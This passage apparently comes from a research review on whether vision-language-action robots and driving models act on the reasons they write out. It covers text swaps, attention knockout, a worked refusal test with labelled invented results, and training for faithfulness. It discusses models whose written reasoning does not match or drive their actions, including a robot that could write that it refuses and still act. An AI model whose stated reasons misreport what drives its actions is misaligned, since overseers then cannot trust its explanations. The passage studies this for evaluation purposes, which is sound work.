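The tests so far change what goes into the policy or the policy's weights. A tester can also change its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from the image to the action. (For models that write before they act, replacing the reasoning text is a related intervention.)

Shi and colleagues did this with attention knockout. Attention lets one part of a network's computation use information from another part. The VLAs they studied first process the image and the instruction, then produce an action from the result. The researchers blocked particular routes between these parts and measured how often the robot still completed its task. The table gives success rates in two of LIBERO's sets of simulated tasks, each based on 200 attempts.

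| Blocked route | π0.5, long tasks | π0.5, goal tasks | OpenVLA, long tasks | OpenVLA, goal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 58.0% | 74.5% |
| From image to action | 0.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 16.0% |
| From text to action | 39.0% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Between image and text, before the action | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both of the routes involving text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

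On the goal tasks, π0.5 did just as well when its action could not draw on the text directly, but success fell to 11.5% when the researchers blocked the earlier exchange between image and text. The instruction had probably already influenced how the network represented the image, and the action could still draw on that representation. The first result therefore doesn't show that π0.5 ignored the instruction.

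The researchers also checked that blocking a route doesn't automatically break the model. Blocking only the instruction words while π0.5 produced its action lowered performance by 1.3 percentage points on average, whereas blocking the image lowered it by 95.9.

One result suggests that some of the damage comes from the intervention itself. On the long tasks, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced π0.5's success to zero, but also blocking the route from text to action raised it to 71.5%. If the model had failed because it lacked information, removing more information should not have helped. It seems more likely that text processed without the image caused the failures, and that hiding this text removed the problem. The objection to black squares in an image applies here too, because the network never had to work with such activations in training.

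Knockout tests whether a route is necessary. Shi and colleagues point out that other interventions, such as copying activations from one run into another, are needed to show that certain activations are *sufficient*. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses such copying, and changes to individual internal features, on five VLAs and one policy that takes no language input. The six earlier studies it lists each intervened on one to three kinds of policy.

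To apply this to a refusal, we could record the activations from a run in which the robot sets off and copy some of them into a run in which it refuses. If it then sets off, those activations were enough to reverse the decision. We would still have to find out what they represent. Copying a whole layer might transfer everything the network had computed about the kitchen, so it wouldn't show that the hand in the sink caused the refusal.

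### A worked test for the sponge refusal

Suppose the sponge is in the sink and a VLA-controlled robot refuses to fetch it, giving the reason "There is a hand in the sink." We want to know whether the hand causes such refusals. The test needs two scores:

$$\text{lift}=\frac{\text{refusals that end when we change the cited feature}}{\text{refusals tested}}$$

$$\text{stay}=\frac{\text{refusals that remain when we change an uncited feature}}{\text{refusals tested}}$$

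Neither score is enough on its own. A robot that sets off whenever anything changes has a lift of 100%, and a robot that never moves has a stay of 100%. Subtracting the share of refusals that end after an uncited change gives

$$\text{lift}-(1-\text{stay})$$

which is zero for both of these robots and 100% for a perfect result.

We collect 100 simulated kitchens in which the robot refused and gave this reason. We then run each kitchen again with one change at a time. A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so we use the same seed in both runs of a pair. These are invented results:

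| Change | Robot sets off | Robot still refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None, same seed | 0 | 100 |
| None, new seed | 5 | 95 |
| Remove the hand (cited) | 78 | 22 |
| Move the kettle | 4 | 96 |
| Recolour the worktop | 6 | 94 |
| Brighten the kitchen | 39 | 61 |

The lift is 78%. The stay averages 84% across the three uncited features, but it varies widely. Moving the kettle gives a stay of 96% and a combined score of 74%, while brightening the kitchen gives a stay of 61% and a combined score of 39%. The hand matters in most of these refusals, but the lighting, which the robot didn't mention, also matters in many of them.

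The lighting may affect the robot's decision by changing how it perceives the hand. Perhaps it mistakes a hand in dim light for something more dangerous. To check, we could brighten the kitchens again with no hand in the sink. If the robot then sets off equally often in dim and bright kitchens, the lighting probably affects only how it perceives the hand.

The 22 refusals that remained don't prove that the hand was irrelevant in those kitchens, because there may have been a second sufficient cause, such as dim light. To test this, we could remove the hand *and* brighten the kitchen. If the robot then sets off in 15 of the 22, although neither change was enough alone, "There is a hand in the sink" was an incomplete explanation in those 15. We would need to look for other causes in the remaining seven.

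The first two rows of the table measure random variation. With the same seed and no change, the robot should do the same thing every time, and if it doesn't, the simulation isn't reproducible. With a new seed, the robot stopped refusing in five cases by chance. An edit can have a similar effect if it changes how many random numbers the simulator uses, because every later number then shifts. Using separate random number generators for the policy and the simulator helps prevent this. We can't fix the seed on a real robot, so we should run each version of the scene several times in random order.

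The sample also has to be large enough:

| Kitchens tested | Refusals that end | Lift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 100 | 78 | 78% | 69% to 85% |
| 400 | 312 | 78% | 74% to 82% |

These intervals assume that the kitchens are independent. If we ran one kitchen with 100 different seeds, we would learn a lot about that kitchen but very little about others. When changing uncited features, it is better to choose changes about as noticeable as removing the hand, such as removing a mug from beside the sink. Recolouring a teaspoon would almost always leave the refusal in place, so it would inflate the stay score.

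Paired runs also diverge once the robot moves differently. Suppose the robot originally reached halfway to the sink before it refused. When we move the kettle, the arm takes a slightly different path, which changes the camera's view of the sink, and the robot no longer detects the hand. The robot would then go ahead because of the kettle's new position, even though the kettle had played no part in the original refusal.

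So we should compare the decisions before the runs diverge. If the robot refuses at the start, we can compare its first decision in each run. If it refuses halfway through, we can replay its original movements in the edited kitchen up to that point and then let the policy choose. The hand has to be absent throughout the replay, just as objects are absent for the whole two-second window that Chembu and colleagues use. If the hand disappears only at the last moment, a robot with a memory may still refuse because it saw the hand a second earlier.

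## Does the reasoning a robot writes out drive what it does?

A tester can check the reason "There is a hand in the sink" by taking the hand away. If the robot writes its reasoning before it acts, the tester can also leave the hand where it is and change the sentence. If the text helps to produce the refusal, the robot should be more likely to reach into the sink when the text reads "The sink is clear." Researchers have made swaps like this in driving models and robot arms, but they looked at braking, turning and grasping rather than refusing. The results vary widely between models.

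### Where the text sits

Text can only drive an action that comes after it and can read it. In several recent designs, the action does neither.

| When the robot writes the text | What the action draws on | Could this text have produced this action? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Camera image, instruction and the new text | Yes, though the action may bypass it |
| While the robot is moving | Camera image, instruction and perhaps older text | No, but older text could have |
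| After the decision | Camera image and instruction | No |
| Never (text used only in training) | Camera image and instruction | There is no text |

In *Fast ECoT*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) speed up a robot arm of the first kind, which writes out the task, a plan, the current subtask, a movement command and the positions of objects before choosing each action. This took about five seconds per step. On average, only 8.4% of the plan changed between steps, so their faster version reuses old text. Its quickest variant lets the arm move while the text updates in the background, which cuts the wait to about 0.7 seconds. The action may then depend on outdated text. For example, if a hand enters the sink between two updates, the arm could still be acting on the sentence "The sink is clear."

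In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) asked whether the part of the network that produces actions needs to read the reasoning text the network is currently writing. They trained three versions of the same network. The first learned to write reasoning text, and its action part could read that text. The second, TacitVLA, learned from the same text, but its action part could not read what the network was currently writing. The third learned without any reasoning text.

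| Test | No text in training | Action reads current text | TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus (altered manipulation tasks), success | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% |
| Simulated driving, scene score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% |
| RMBench (tasks that need memory), success | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| RoboMME (tasks that need memory), success | 46.5% | 45.8% | 48.1% |

Learning to write the text brought a clear improvement on three of the four tests, while letting the action part read the text made little difference on any of them. So a robot can gain some of its skill from reasoning text even though its actions never depend on the text it has just written. Lu and colleagues point out that the text adds no new information, because it comes from the same camera image and instruction that the action part already has. In the version that reads its text, the text could still sway the choice, for example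 by misdescribing the image.

Text that a robot wrote at earlier steps can affect what it does. In an RMBench task called Press Button, only the robot's stored notes record how many times it has pressed the button. TacitVLA, which writes each note while the arm is moving and reads it at the next step, succeeded 74.3% of the time. The version without notes succeeded 7.7% of the time.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes ERVLA, a system that is trained on reasoning text but normally writes none when it acts. According to the paper, writing text before acting makes control unreliable because errors in the text carry over into the movement. During training, a signal controls whether the network writes its reasoning, so an engineer could presumably turn the text back on. But if an owner did this to find out why the robot refused yesterday,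 the network would be running in a different mode from the one it was in when it refused.

### What developers claim for it

Developers often present a robot's reasoning text as an account of how it made its decision. Duan and colleagues describe robots that "think out loud" in text that encodes their thought process before they act. NVIDIA calls the text of its Alpamayo driving models a "chain of causation". Nguyen and colleagues report that Alpamayo's developers measured how well the text matches the driving but did not publish their method.

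In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose that a car decide first and explain afterwards. They suggest using the explanations for safety audits and operator oversight, although by design the explanations play no part in the decisions an auditor would check. Lu and colleagues, more cautiously, mention that TacitVLA's text could help people interpret a car's behaviour, but leave this to future work.

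### Stopping the text early

One way to test these claims is truncation, in which the tester makes the robot act before it has finished writing. Duan and colleagues do this after each part of the text and measure how far the resulting action is from the usual one:

$$AF_i=\lVert A_i-A\rVert_1$$

*A* is the action the robot chooses after writing the full text, and $A_i$ is the action it chooses after writing only the first *i* parts. The score, called action faithfulness, is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. Suppose an action consists of three numbers, for forward movement, sideways movement and grip. With the full text, the robot chooses (0.5, 0.0, 1.0), and with no text it chooses (0.4, 0.1, 1.0). The score for no text is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2. A larger score means that the action depended more on the missing text.

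In simulated tasks, the score was notably low when the arm had to act without any text, which means its action was already close to the one it would choose after writing out all its reasoning. Duan and colleagues think this is because they built on a network whose earlier training did not involve reasoning text. The variant that writes in the background also generally scored lower, probably because its text lags behind the action.

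A high score would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because it would show that the text affects the action but not that the effect is sensible. An arm that jerks at random whenever its text stops mid-plan would get a very high score. A low score is also hard to apply to a refusal, because the researchers averaged over 1,000 steps. If the text decided the action at only five of them, the average would barely change.

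### Swapping the text in a driving model

Replacing the written reasoning gives a clearer answer, because the tester can choose text that calls for a particular action. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the text that ORION and two versions of Alpamayo wrote in the CARLA driving simulator, and kept the camera images and random numbers the same. ORION writes three answers before it plans a path: a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision. Alpamayo writes a single sentence.

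The researchers first replaced each model's text with an identical copy. If this had changed the planned path, later effects might have come from the swapping process instead of the words. Alpamayo's path did not change at all. ORION's moved by less than 2 mm over three seconds, probably because of rounding in the graphics processor.

ORION's text matched its changes of speed best of the three, with agreement of 74% to 100% depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. For Alpamayo v1.5, agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a car blocking the lane. The researchers attribute these drops in agreement near obstacles to timing, since Alpamayo slowed early and was already crawling while its text still called for braking.

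The swaps reversed this ranking. The table shows how much each inserted text changed the distance ORION planned to travel in the next three seconds, averaged over nine runs on each of two empty roads.

| Text inserted into ORION | City road | Suburban road |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.000 m | 0.000 m |
| Text from a moment when it braked | −0.426 m | −0.310 m |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.417 m | −0.240 m |
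| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.818 m | −1.141 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, slow down and stop | +0.187 m | +0.090 m |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.220 m | +0.130 m |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.172 m | +0.124 m |

In the single run mentioned earlier, the braking text shortened the planned path by 0.437 m and the shuffled version by 0.429 m. Repeating "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 m, nearly twice as much. On the suburban road, shuffling removed about a quarter of the effect, so word order may matter a little there.

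The braking text mentions a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but the decision it gives is to maintain speed and follow the lane. The texts that do call for braking made ORION plan to travel further. When the researchers continued the simulation with the pedestrian text inserted at every step, the car averaged 8.17 m/s, compared with 6.45 m/s with its own text.

The length of the text seems to matter more than its meaning. Three repetitions of "depicts" lengthened the planned path on the city road by 0.232 m, and 150 repetitions shortened it by 3.716 m. At many steps, changing the objects and the decision in the braking text made no difference, while changing the bland description of the scene did. ORION's text and driving probably agree so often because both depend on the same camera image.

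Alpamayo v1.5 responded in the direction that the words called for. The distances here are for the next two seconds:

| Text inserted into Alpamayo v1.5 | City road | Suburban road |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.000 m | 0.000 m |
| Clear road, accelerate | +0.083 m | +0.233 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | −0.346 m | −0.334 m |
| Stationary car in the lane, stop | −0.391 m | −0.328 m |

These small differences add up. After 5.9 seconds on the city road, the car had travelled 14.9 m less than usual with the pedestrian text and 20.1 m less with the stationary-car text. On the suburban road, the car got stuck in all four trials with its own text, which described speed bumps and animals that weren't there, but it reached the end every time with the accelerate text.

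The older Alpamayo R1 also responded in the right direction, but its planned path shortened by only 4 to 7 cm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to extra training that rewarded v1.5 for agreement between text and action. That is plausible, but v1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, so the comparison can't show how much each of the three contributed.

### When the camera and the text disagree

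On an empty road, little in the camera images contradicts the text, so Nguyen and colleagues also placed obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly told Alpamayo v1.5 that the road was clear and that it should accelerate. When the model used its own text instead, the car stopped for the obstacle in every run.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the "road is clear" text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
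| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that text can override what the camera shows when an obstacle is hard to see, but not when it is obvious. With four runs per obstacle, the difference between the two pedestrians is not meaningful, but the difference between the pedestrians and the car is probably real.

For the stopped car, the swap shows that the camera was enough to stop Alpamayo without help from the text. The text may still have contributed in normal driving, and might also have been enough on its own, just as either of two checks would have stopped the sponge robot. So the model may depend on its text for a pedestrian at the kerb but not for a car in the lane, and one overall verdict on its faithfulness would hide this difference.

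A major limitation of these results is that Alpamayo learned from real driving, so its vision probably works less well on CARLA's artificial images. That would give the text more influence than usual. Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of the effects as upper bounds and expect Alpamayo to follow the camera over the text more often on real roads. The limitation doesn't apply to ORION, whose training data came from CARLA.

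### The stated decision and the stated reason

The texts that made Alpamayo brake had two parts, an order to stop and a reason for stopping. Changing the reason from a pedestrian to a car made little difference to the planned path, and the researchers never combined an order to accelerate with a pedestrian in the lane. The word "stop" may have caused the braking by itself. That would meet Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition, which requires the path to follow an edited manoeuvre, but it would not show whether the reason has any effect.

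Lin and colleagues came closer to separating the two. One of their models chooses directions in underground car parks for the carmaker Li Auto. It describes the signs it can see, states a decision, and then repeats the decision as its answer. They first replaced every description and decision with the same text, which describes an exit sign on the right and states a decision to turn right. The model's F1 score, a measure of how good its answers are, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

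They then kept the model's own description of each scene and swapped only the directions in its decision. In one example, the edited text says that *because of a sign pointing left* the car should turn right. F1 fell to 16.80%, almost as far as before. Lin and colleagues take this as proof that the model follows the conclusion of its reasoning and doesn't merely match words. But the conclusion contains the answer nearly word for word, so a model that only copied it would get the same result. The model rarely answered correctly, even though the correct reason was still in the text and the sign was still in the camera image.

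The text had much less influence on a second task, in which a model plots a path to a target such as a parked car. The fixed text, which always described a silver SUV on the right, raised the average error from 1.83 m to 2.00 m. Lin and colleagues also measured the influence of the text by replacing it with blank padding $\tilde r$:

$$c_r=\log p(d\mid v,p,r)-\log p(d\mid v,p,\tilde r)$$

Here *d* is the correct decision, *v* the image, *p* the instruction and *r* the text. The average was 1.81 for directions and 0.09 for paths. If these are natural logarithms, the text made the correct direction about six times as likely but the correct path only 9% more likely. A path is a series of coordinates that the text doesn't contain, so the model can't copy the path from the text.

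Lin and colleagues recommend putting the text after the decision. With this order, their direction model scored 74.50%, compared with 72.14% when it wrote first and 73.49% when it learned without text. A robot arm succeeded in 69.2% of its tasks instead of 67.1%. The car can also act sooner, after three tokens, without waiting for about 130 more.

The drawback of deciding first is that the explanation can't influence the decision, while the decision can influence the explanation. A tester could check how much this matters by forcing the model to answer "turn left" where it would have turned right. If it then writes a fluent justification for turning left, its explanations adapt to whatever decision they follow. They may still be true, but their fluency isn't evidence of it.

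### Correcting mistaken text

Swaps with invented text show what a model can respond to. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, asked something more practical: does a robot behave better if its reasoning becomes more accurate? Their method, TRUST, adds a second network that reads the camera image and the unfinished text, and predicts whether the finished text will be correct. When the prediction is too low, TRUST changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

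$$p_{\text{new}}(w)\propto p(w)\,e^{\beta(g_w-\bar g)}$$

Here *p(w)* is the original probability of token *w*, and $g_w$ is the predicted log-odds that the text will turn out correct if the model writes *w* next. $\bar g$ is the average of $g_w$ over the ten tokens, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are only two candidates, "accelerate" with a probability of 0.80 and "decelerate" with 0.20, and their predicted chances of leading to a correct text are 47.5% and 52.5%. With β at 15, the value used for driving, the probability of "decelerate" rises to about 0.83.

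Karnik and colleagues applied this to Alpamayo 1.5. Claude Opus 5 judged 730 of the texts, and the share it rated correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave lower scores on 100 scenes, but the share it rated correct also rose, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

TRUST also had fewer collisions on 300 hard clips, where the share of runs with a collision fell from 15.33% (46 runs) to 10.67% (32 runs). Over all 888 clips, the rate fell only from 16.22% to 15.32%, which could easily be chance, and the clips outside the hard group had six more collisions with TRUST.

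The choice of hard clips could also exaggerate TRUST's benefit. These are the clips on which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded path. Some of those runs were probably unlucky, so a second attempt would tend to look better even without TRUST. However, a rival method that generated four texts and used the best one had the same advantage, and it had no fewer collisions than the uncorrected model. Luck is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement.

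A text swap in one scene gives more direct evidence that the text mattered. Alpamayo approached a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with a text about the arrow, the car planned to stop, and the best of its six sampled paths was on average 2.02 m from the recorded path, instead of 8.83 m. The clips in this study also include real recorded paths, so they are probably closer to Alpamayo's training data than CARLA is. As with the earlier swaps, though, the new text changed the decision as well as the reason.

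### A robot arm that does as well with gibberish

The same method had a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. TRUST raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether the arm was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its statements about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. But task success over 1,509 simulated episodes went from 78.86% to 78.26%. The correction turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

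Karnik and colleagues then compared what DeepThinkVLA wrote with how the robot arm's fingers moved. After the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved in the matching direction 9.0% of the time, in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time, and by no more than 2 mm the remaining 76.1% of the time.

The 76.1% figure overstates the problem because the researchers watched the fingers only for the next ten steps, and a robot that writes "grasp the cup" when its arm is still across the table should not close its fingers yet. The contradictions are harder to explain. When the text said to release an object, the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

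Finally, they replaced the text in 100 episodes:

| Text that DeepThinkVLA received | Task success | Gripper command differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Correct text | 89% | 19.1% |
| Holding and not holding reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial relations changed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Grasp and release reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
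| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The arm succeeded at least as often with gibberish or no text as with its own reasoning, although none of the differences is statistically reliable. Reversing "grasp" and "release" in the text changed the gripper's commands about as often as inserting the correct text did, even though the reversal should have badly disrupted an arm that followed its text.

The last column shows that the text affects the movements somewhat, but it probably overstates the effect, because paired runs diverge after the first difference.

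### How the text can matter in some tasks and not in others

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that correct text restored much of the success DeepThinkVLA had lost on tasks where only the language specifies the goal. This finding and the gibberish result can both be right, although they seem to contradict each other.

In the experiment by Karnik and colleagues, the arm still had its camera image and the original instruction however the researchers changed the reasoning text. If the instruction says to put the cream cheese in the bowl, the network doesn't need the text to repeat it. But if two goals are possible in the same scene and the network can't get the right one from anywhere else, a text that names it may decide what the arm does. Researchers can't detect this by swapping the text while leaving the instruction intact.

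The content of the text may matter as well. According to Karnik and colleagues, the other study found that DeepThinkVLA's actions are sensitive to the objects named in the text but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps. The text may therefore help the robot choose its target but have little effect on when its fingers close.

A third possibility is that 100 episodes were too few to detect an effect. The uncertainty range for changing object names runs from a 5-point drop in success to a 7-point rise. If the names mattered in only a quarter of the episodes, and changing them lowered success in those episodes by 20 points, the overall drop would be 5 points, which this experiment could have missed.

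These explanations predict different results. If the text is a backup, removing the instruction should make the text matter much more, and changing the object names should send the arm to the wrong object. If neither happens, the backup explanation is wrong. Testers should run this test on tasks where the scene allows several goals, since otherwise the arm can succeed by repeating motions it learned in training.

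### What this means for a written refusal

None of these experiments involved a robot that declined a request and wrote down why. They do show what a test of such a robot would need. Suppose the robot writes "There is a hand in the sink, so I will not reach" and stays still. The sentence contains a reason and a decision, and a tester can change each separately:

| Inserted text | Only the decision words matter | Only the reason matters | The text has no influence |
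|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in the sink, so I will not reach | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Hand in the sink, so I will reach | Sets off | Refuses | Refuses |
| The sink is clear, so I will not reach | Refuses | Sets off | Refuses |
| The sink is clear, so I will reach | Sets off | Sets off | Refuses |

A test that uses only the first and last texts can't distinguish between the first two possibilities. Judging by the car-park experiment of Lin and colleagues, the decision words may well have the most influence. "I will not reach" would then be part of the cause of the refusal, while the hand, which is what the owner wants to know about, might have had no effect. The two middle texts contradict themselves, and a robot may react to that oddness, so a tester should repeat them in several wordings. The tester could also shuffle the words of the last text. If the robot still sets off, it isn't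 responding to what the words mean.

As with altered images, swaps that end a refusal are better evidence than swaps that cause one. ORION slowed down when its text was a long string of "depicts", so strange text can make a robot hesitate even when it gives no reason to. Ending a refusal can be dangerous, though, as the pedestrian crashes show, so the tester should do it in simulation.

If no swap has any effect, the text didn't produce the refusal, but the reason it gives may still be right. Seeing the hand may have separately caused both the sentence and the refusal. To find out, the tester has to go back to removing the hand from the scene. For robots that write while moving or after deciding, only the scene test applies, because the written explanation isn't an input to the decision to refuse.

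A robot that refuses a task in writing may still carry it out. If a robot arm can write that it will release an object and then close its fingers, it could also write that it won't touch a knife and then pick it up.

A robot's stored note can be an unfaithful explanation of one refusal and a faithful explanation of a later one. Suppose a robot like TacitVLA stops because of poor light but writes "Hand in the sink" in its notes. The note doesn't give the real reason for that refusal. When the owner turns on the light and asks again, the robot reads the note and refuses because of it. The note would then be a faithful explanation of the second refusal, even though there was never a hand in the sink.

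## Can robots be built or trained to explain themselves faithfully?

A stored note can cause a later refusal because the robot reads it back. Developers can build a robot whose explanation influences its decision in the same way. They can also check the robot's words against its movements while it operates, or reward a match between the two during training.

### Letting the part that refuses give the reason

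The simplest design rule is that the component that refuses should also give the reason. Thielstrom and colleagues' robot does this by drawing its replies from a record of what stopped it. A language model may reword the record, but it should not also receive the camera image, because it could then give a more appealing reason based on the image instead of the recorded one.

The rule works only if no other component can stop the robot unnoticed. If every check passes but a learned arm controller freezes, the record is empty. The robot should then report "No check stopped me, but my arm didn't move" instead of guessing.

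This design makes the robot less flexible, because it can refuse only for reasons that someone built in. If its checks cover only hands, heat and ambiguous requests, it will fetch a sponge soaked in bleach. Concept bottlenecks have the same limitation, since every decision must pass through a fixed list of named concepts. A learned network might stop in situations that nobody listed, but then no component can identify the cause. A developer could allow such refusals and have the robot label them as unexplained.

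Faithfulness can also reduce performance, as Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*. Their robot's planner writes a series of waypoints, each with a target position for the arm, a gripper state and a duration. A second network turns the waypoints into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the instruction. The researchers erased each target by replacing it with the arm's current position. On LIBERO's long tasks, the success rate stayed at 91.0%. Erasing the target changed the movements only 0.6% as much as drawing new random noise did, while swapping the main camera image changed them 2.81 times as much as new noise did.

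This is a problem for a planner that refuses by setting every target to "stay where you are". The network had learned to work without the target, so the arm would probably have kept moving. *LangForce* (2026) reports a similar result for instructions. A model that never received an instruction succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that did, because the scene alone was almost enough to identify the task.

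Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of the movement network:

| How the target reaches the movement network | Success | Success lost when the target is erased | Response to a changed camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 91.0% | 0.0 points | 100% (baseline) |
| Into every layer | 15% | 14 points | 27% |
| Into every layer, with restrictions | 96.2% | 7.4 points | 82% |

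The second version failed because the movements the network has to learn add up to roughly the distance from the arm to its target. The network could get the training answers right by dividing up that distance, so it didn't learn to use the camera to correct its movements. In the third version, the target affects only the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. The researchers also blurred the target during training and hid it 15% of the time.

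The restrictions made the target affect the robot's movement without ruining its performance, though Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so the gain over 91.0% is uncertain. The third version still succeeded 88.8% of the time with its targets erased. Its plan had become one of several causes of the movement, and if the planner refused a task, software would still have to stop the arm.

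Generating a plan takes time as well. On a real two-armed robot, the original planner took 1.09 seconds to produce a plan, longer than the movement that followed, so the arms moved only 29% of the time. Generating each waypoint in one pass instead of number by number cut the planning time to 0.125 seconds, and the arms moved 66% of the time.

### Checking the words while the robot runs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, leave the network alone and filter its movements. Their method, SEAL, works with a VLA that writes a plan before it moves:

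1. The VLA writes the steps of the task, which ones it has completed and what comes next, such as "pick up the alphabet soup".
2. It generates ten candidate sequences of movements from the same text. They differ because each starts from different random noise.
3. Ten copies of the simulator play out the candidates, each until the VLA is ready to write again.
4. GPT-4o compares images from before and after each sequence with the written step, and answers whether the robot achieved it.
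5. The robot uses the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

The table shows average success rates for models trained on the largest of three datasets, with 50 trials per task:

| Tasks | No written plan | Written plan | Written plan with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 85% | 89% | 97% |
| Instruction reworded | 73% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 84% | 91% | 98% |
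| New background and camera angle | 28% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 16% | 38% | 53% |

(The 89% is the paper's printed average, but its ten task results average 91%.) With the smallest dataset, the score on new combinations was 16% with SEAL and 18% without it. SEAL can only select from the sequences the VLA generates, so it can't help when none of them is good.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work on a real robot. The robot works in the same simulator that predicts each outcome, so the predictions are perfect. Once GPT-4o approves a sequence, the software sets all ten copies to that sequence's final state. In effect, the robot gets up to ten tries at each step and keeps one that worked. A real robot can't undo dropping a jar, so it would need a learned model of what its movements will do, and Wu and colleagues did not test one. GPT-4o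 also took 7 to 10 seconds per answer and sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object.

Wu and colleagues describe SEAL as enforcing faithfulness, meaning that the robot achieves what it wrote. This doesn't show that the text caused the movement. Suppose the network ignores its text when generating candidate action sequences, and reaches for the soup in seven of every ten and the butter in the other three. If it writes "pick up the soup", SEAL's filter keeps a soup sequence, which the robot would probably have chosen anyway. If it writes "pick up the butter", the filter keeps a butter sequence, so the text affects the outcome, but only through the filter. The success rates don't show how often each of these happened. To find out, a tester would have to swap the text with the filter on and again with it off.

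SEAL also checks only the next step, not the reason for it. If a robot wrote "There is a hand in the sink, so I will stay still", an action sequence that kept the robot still would presumably pass whether or not there was a hand.

However, the filter could produce one faithful refusal. If the software stopped the robot whenever all ten candidates failed, the robot could give the actual reason: "None of the ten movements I tried in simulation would have picked up the sponge."

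### Rewarding movements that match the text

A robot can also be trained to match its movements to its text, so that it doesn't need ten candidates each time. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm whose text consists of numbers: how far it will move and turn, whether the gripper will close, and where the gripper will appear in the camera image. The method, CoRAct, freezes the main network and trains a small addition to choose the random noise that each movement starts from. Training rewards noise that leads to a movement matching the written numbers and to a predicted image with the gripper in the right place.

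The average gap between the written change of position and the generated one fell from 0.40 cm to 0.17 cm, and agreement about the gripper rose from 69.8% to 91.8%. Task success rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on one benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another.

This reward can't distinguish an arm that follows its text from one that ignores it. The text in this training came from human demonstrations, and software calculated the numbers in it from the demonstrated movements. An arm that copied the demonstrator using only the camera image would match the text just as well.

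A second experiment gives better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the text while the robot worked on two simulated tasks:

| Task | CoRAct training | Success with its own text | Success with corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower | No | 24% | 52% |
| Inserting a flower | Yes | 26% | 66% |
| Chemistry tube | No | 22% | 40% |
| Chemistry tube | Yes | 30% | 52% |

Correcting the text helped a lot even before the extra training, so the text was already affecting the arm's movements. The training may have strengthened this effect, but if each figure comes from 50 trials, as in the main tests, the extra improvement could be due to chance. TRUST's corrections made no such difference to DeepThinkVLA. One likely reason is that the text from Zhang and colleagues' robot practically specifies the movement. But the text doesn't say why the robot makes that movement, so the robot could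 faithfully write "I will not move" but couldn't explain why.

### From the camera to the path in five checks

Foutter and colleagues tried to include the reasons. Their driving planner writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre ($z_3$), such as "yield, lane keeping". It then plans a path *a* of 24 points covering the next six seconds. In a faithful planner, by their definition, each part depends only on the one before it:

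$$o\rightarrow z_1\rightarrow z_2\rightarrow z_3\rightarrow a$$

They define this in terms of an intervention on part *k* of the text:

$$p(a\mid do(z_k=z_k'),\,o,\,z_{<k})=\mathbb{E}_{z_{k+1:3}\sim p(\cdot\mid z_k')}\left[p(a\mid z_3)\right]$$

Here *do* means that a tester overwrites the part with $z_k'$. The left side gives the paths the planner then produces, with the camera image *o* and the earlier text still available. The right side gives the paths we would expect if only the new text and whatever follows from it mattered. If the two sides are equal, the image affects the path only through that part of the text. For example, if a tester changes "a tree blocks the lane" to "the lane is clear", the justification, the manoeuvre and the path must all change to match, even though the camera still shows a tree.

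Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a usable car. "Lane keeping" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so the planner needs the image to draw the path. One wrong sentence could also make the car hit a tree. A more practical standard would let the text determine the manoeuvre and the image determine the details, much as Xie and colleagues limited their target to the coarse stage of a movement.

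Foutter and colleagues consider the interventions generally impractical to train on directly. They therefore replace them with five checks on text that the planner has written itself:

1. Does the scene description match the camera image?
2. Does the scene support the justification?
3. Does the justification support the manoeuvre?
4. Does the path carry out the manoeuvre?
5. Does the path do what the justification claims?

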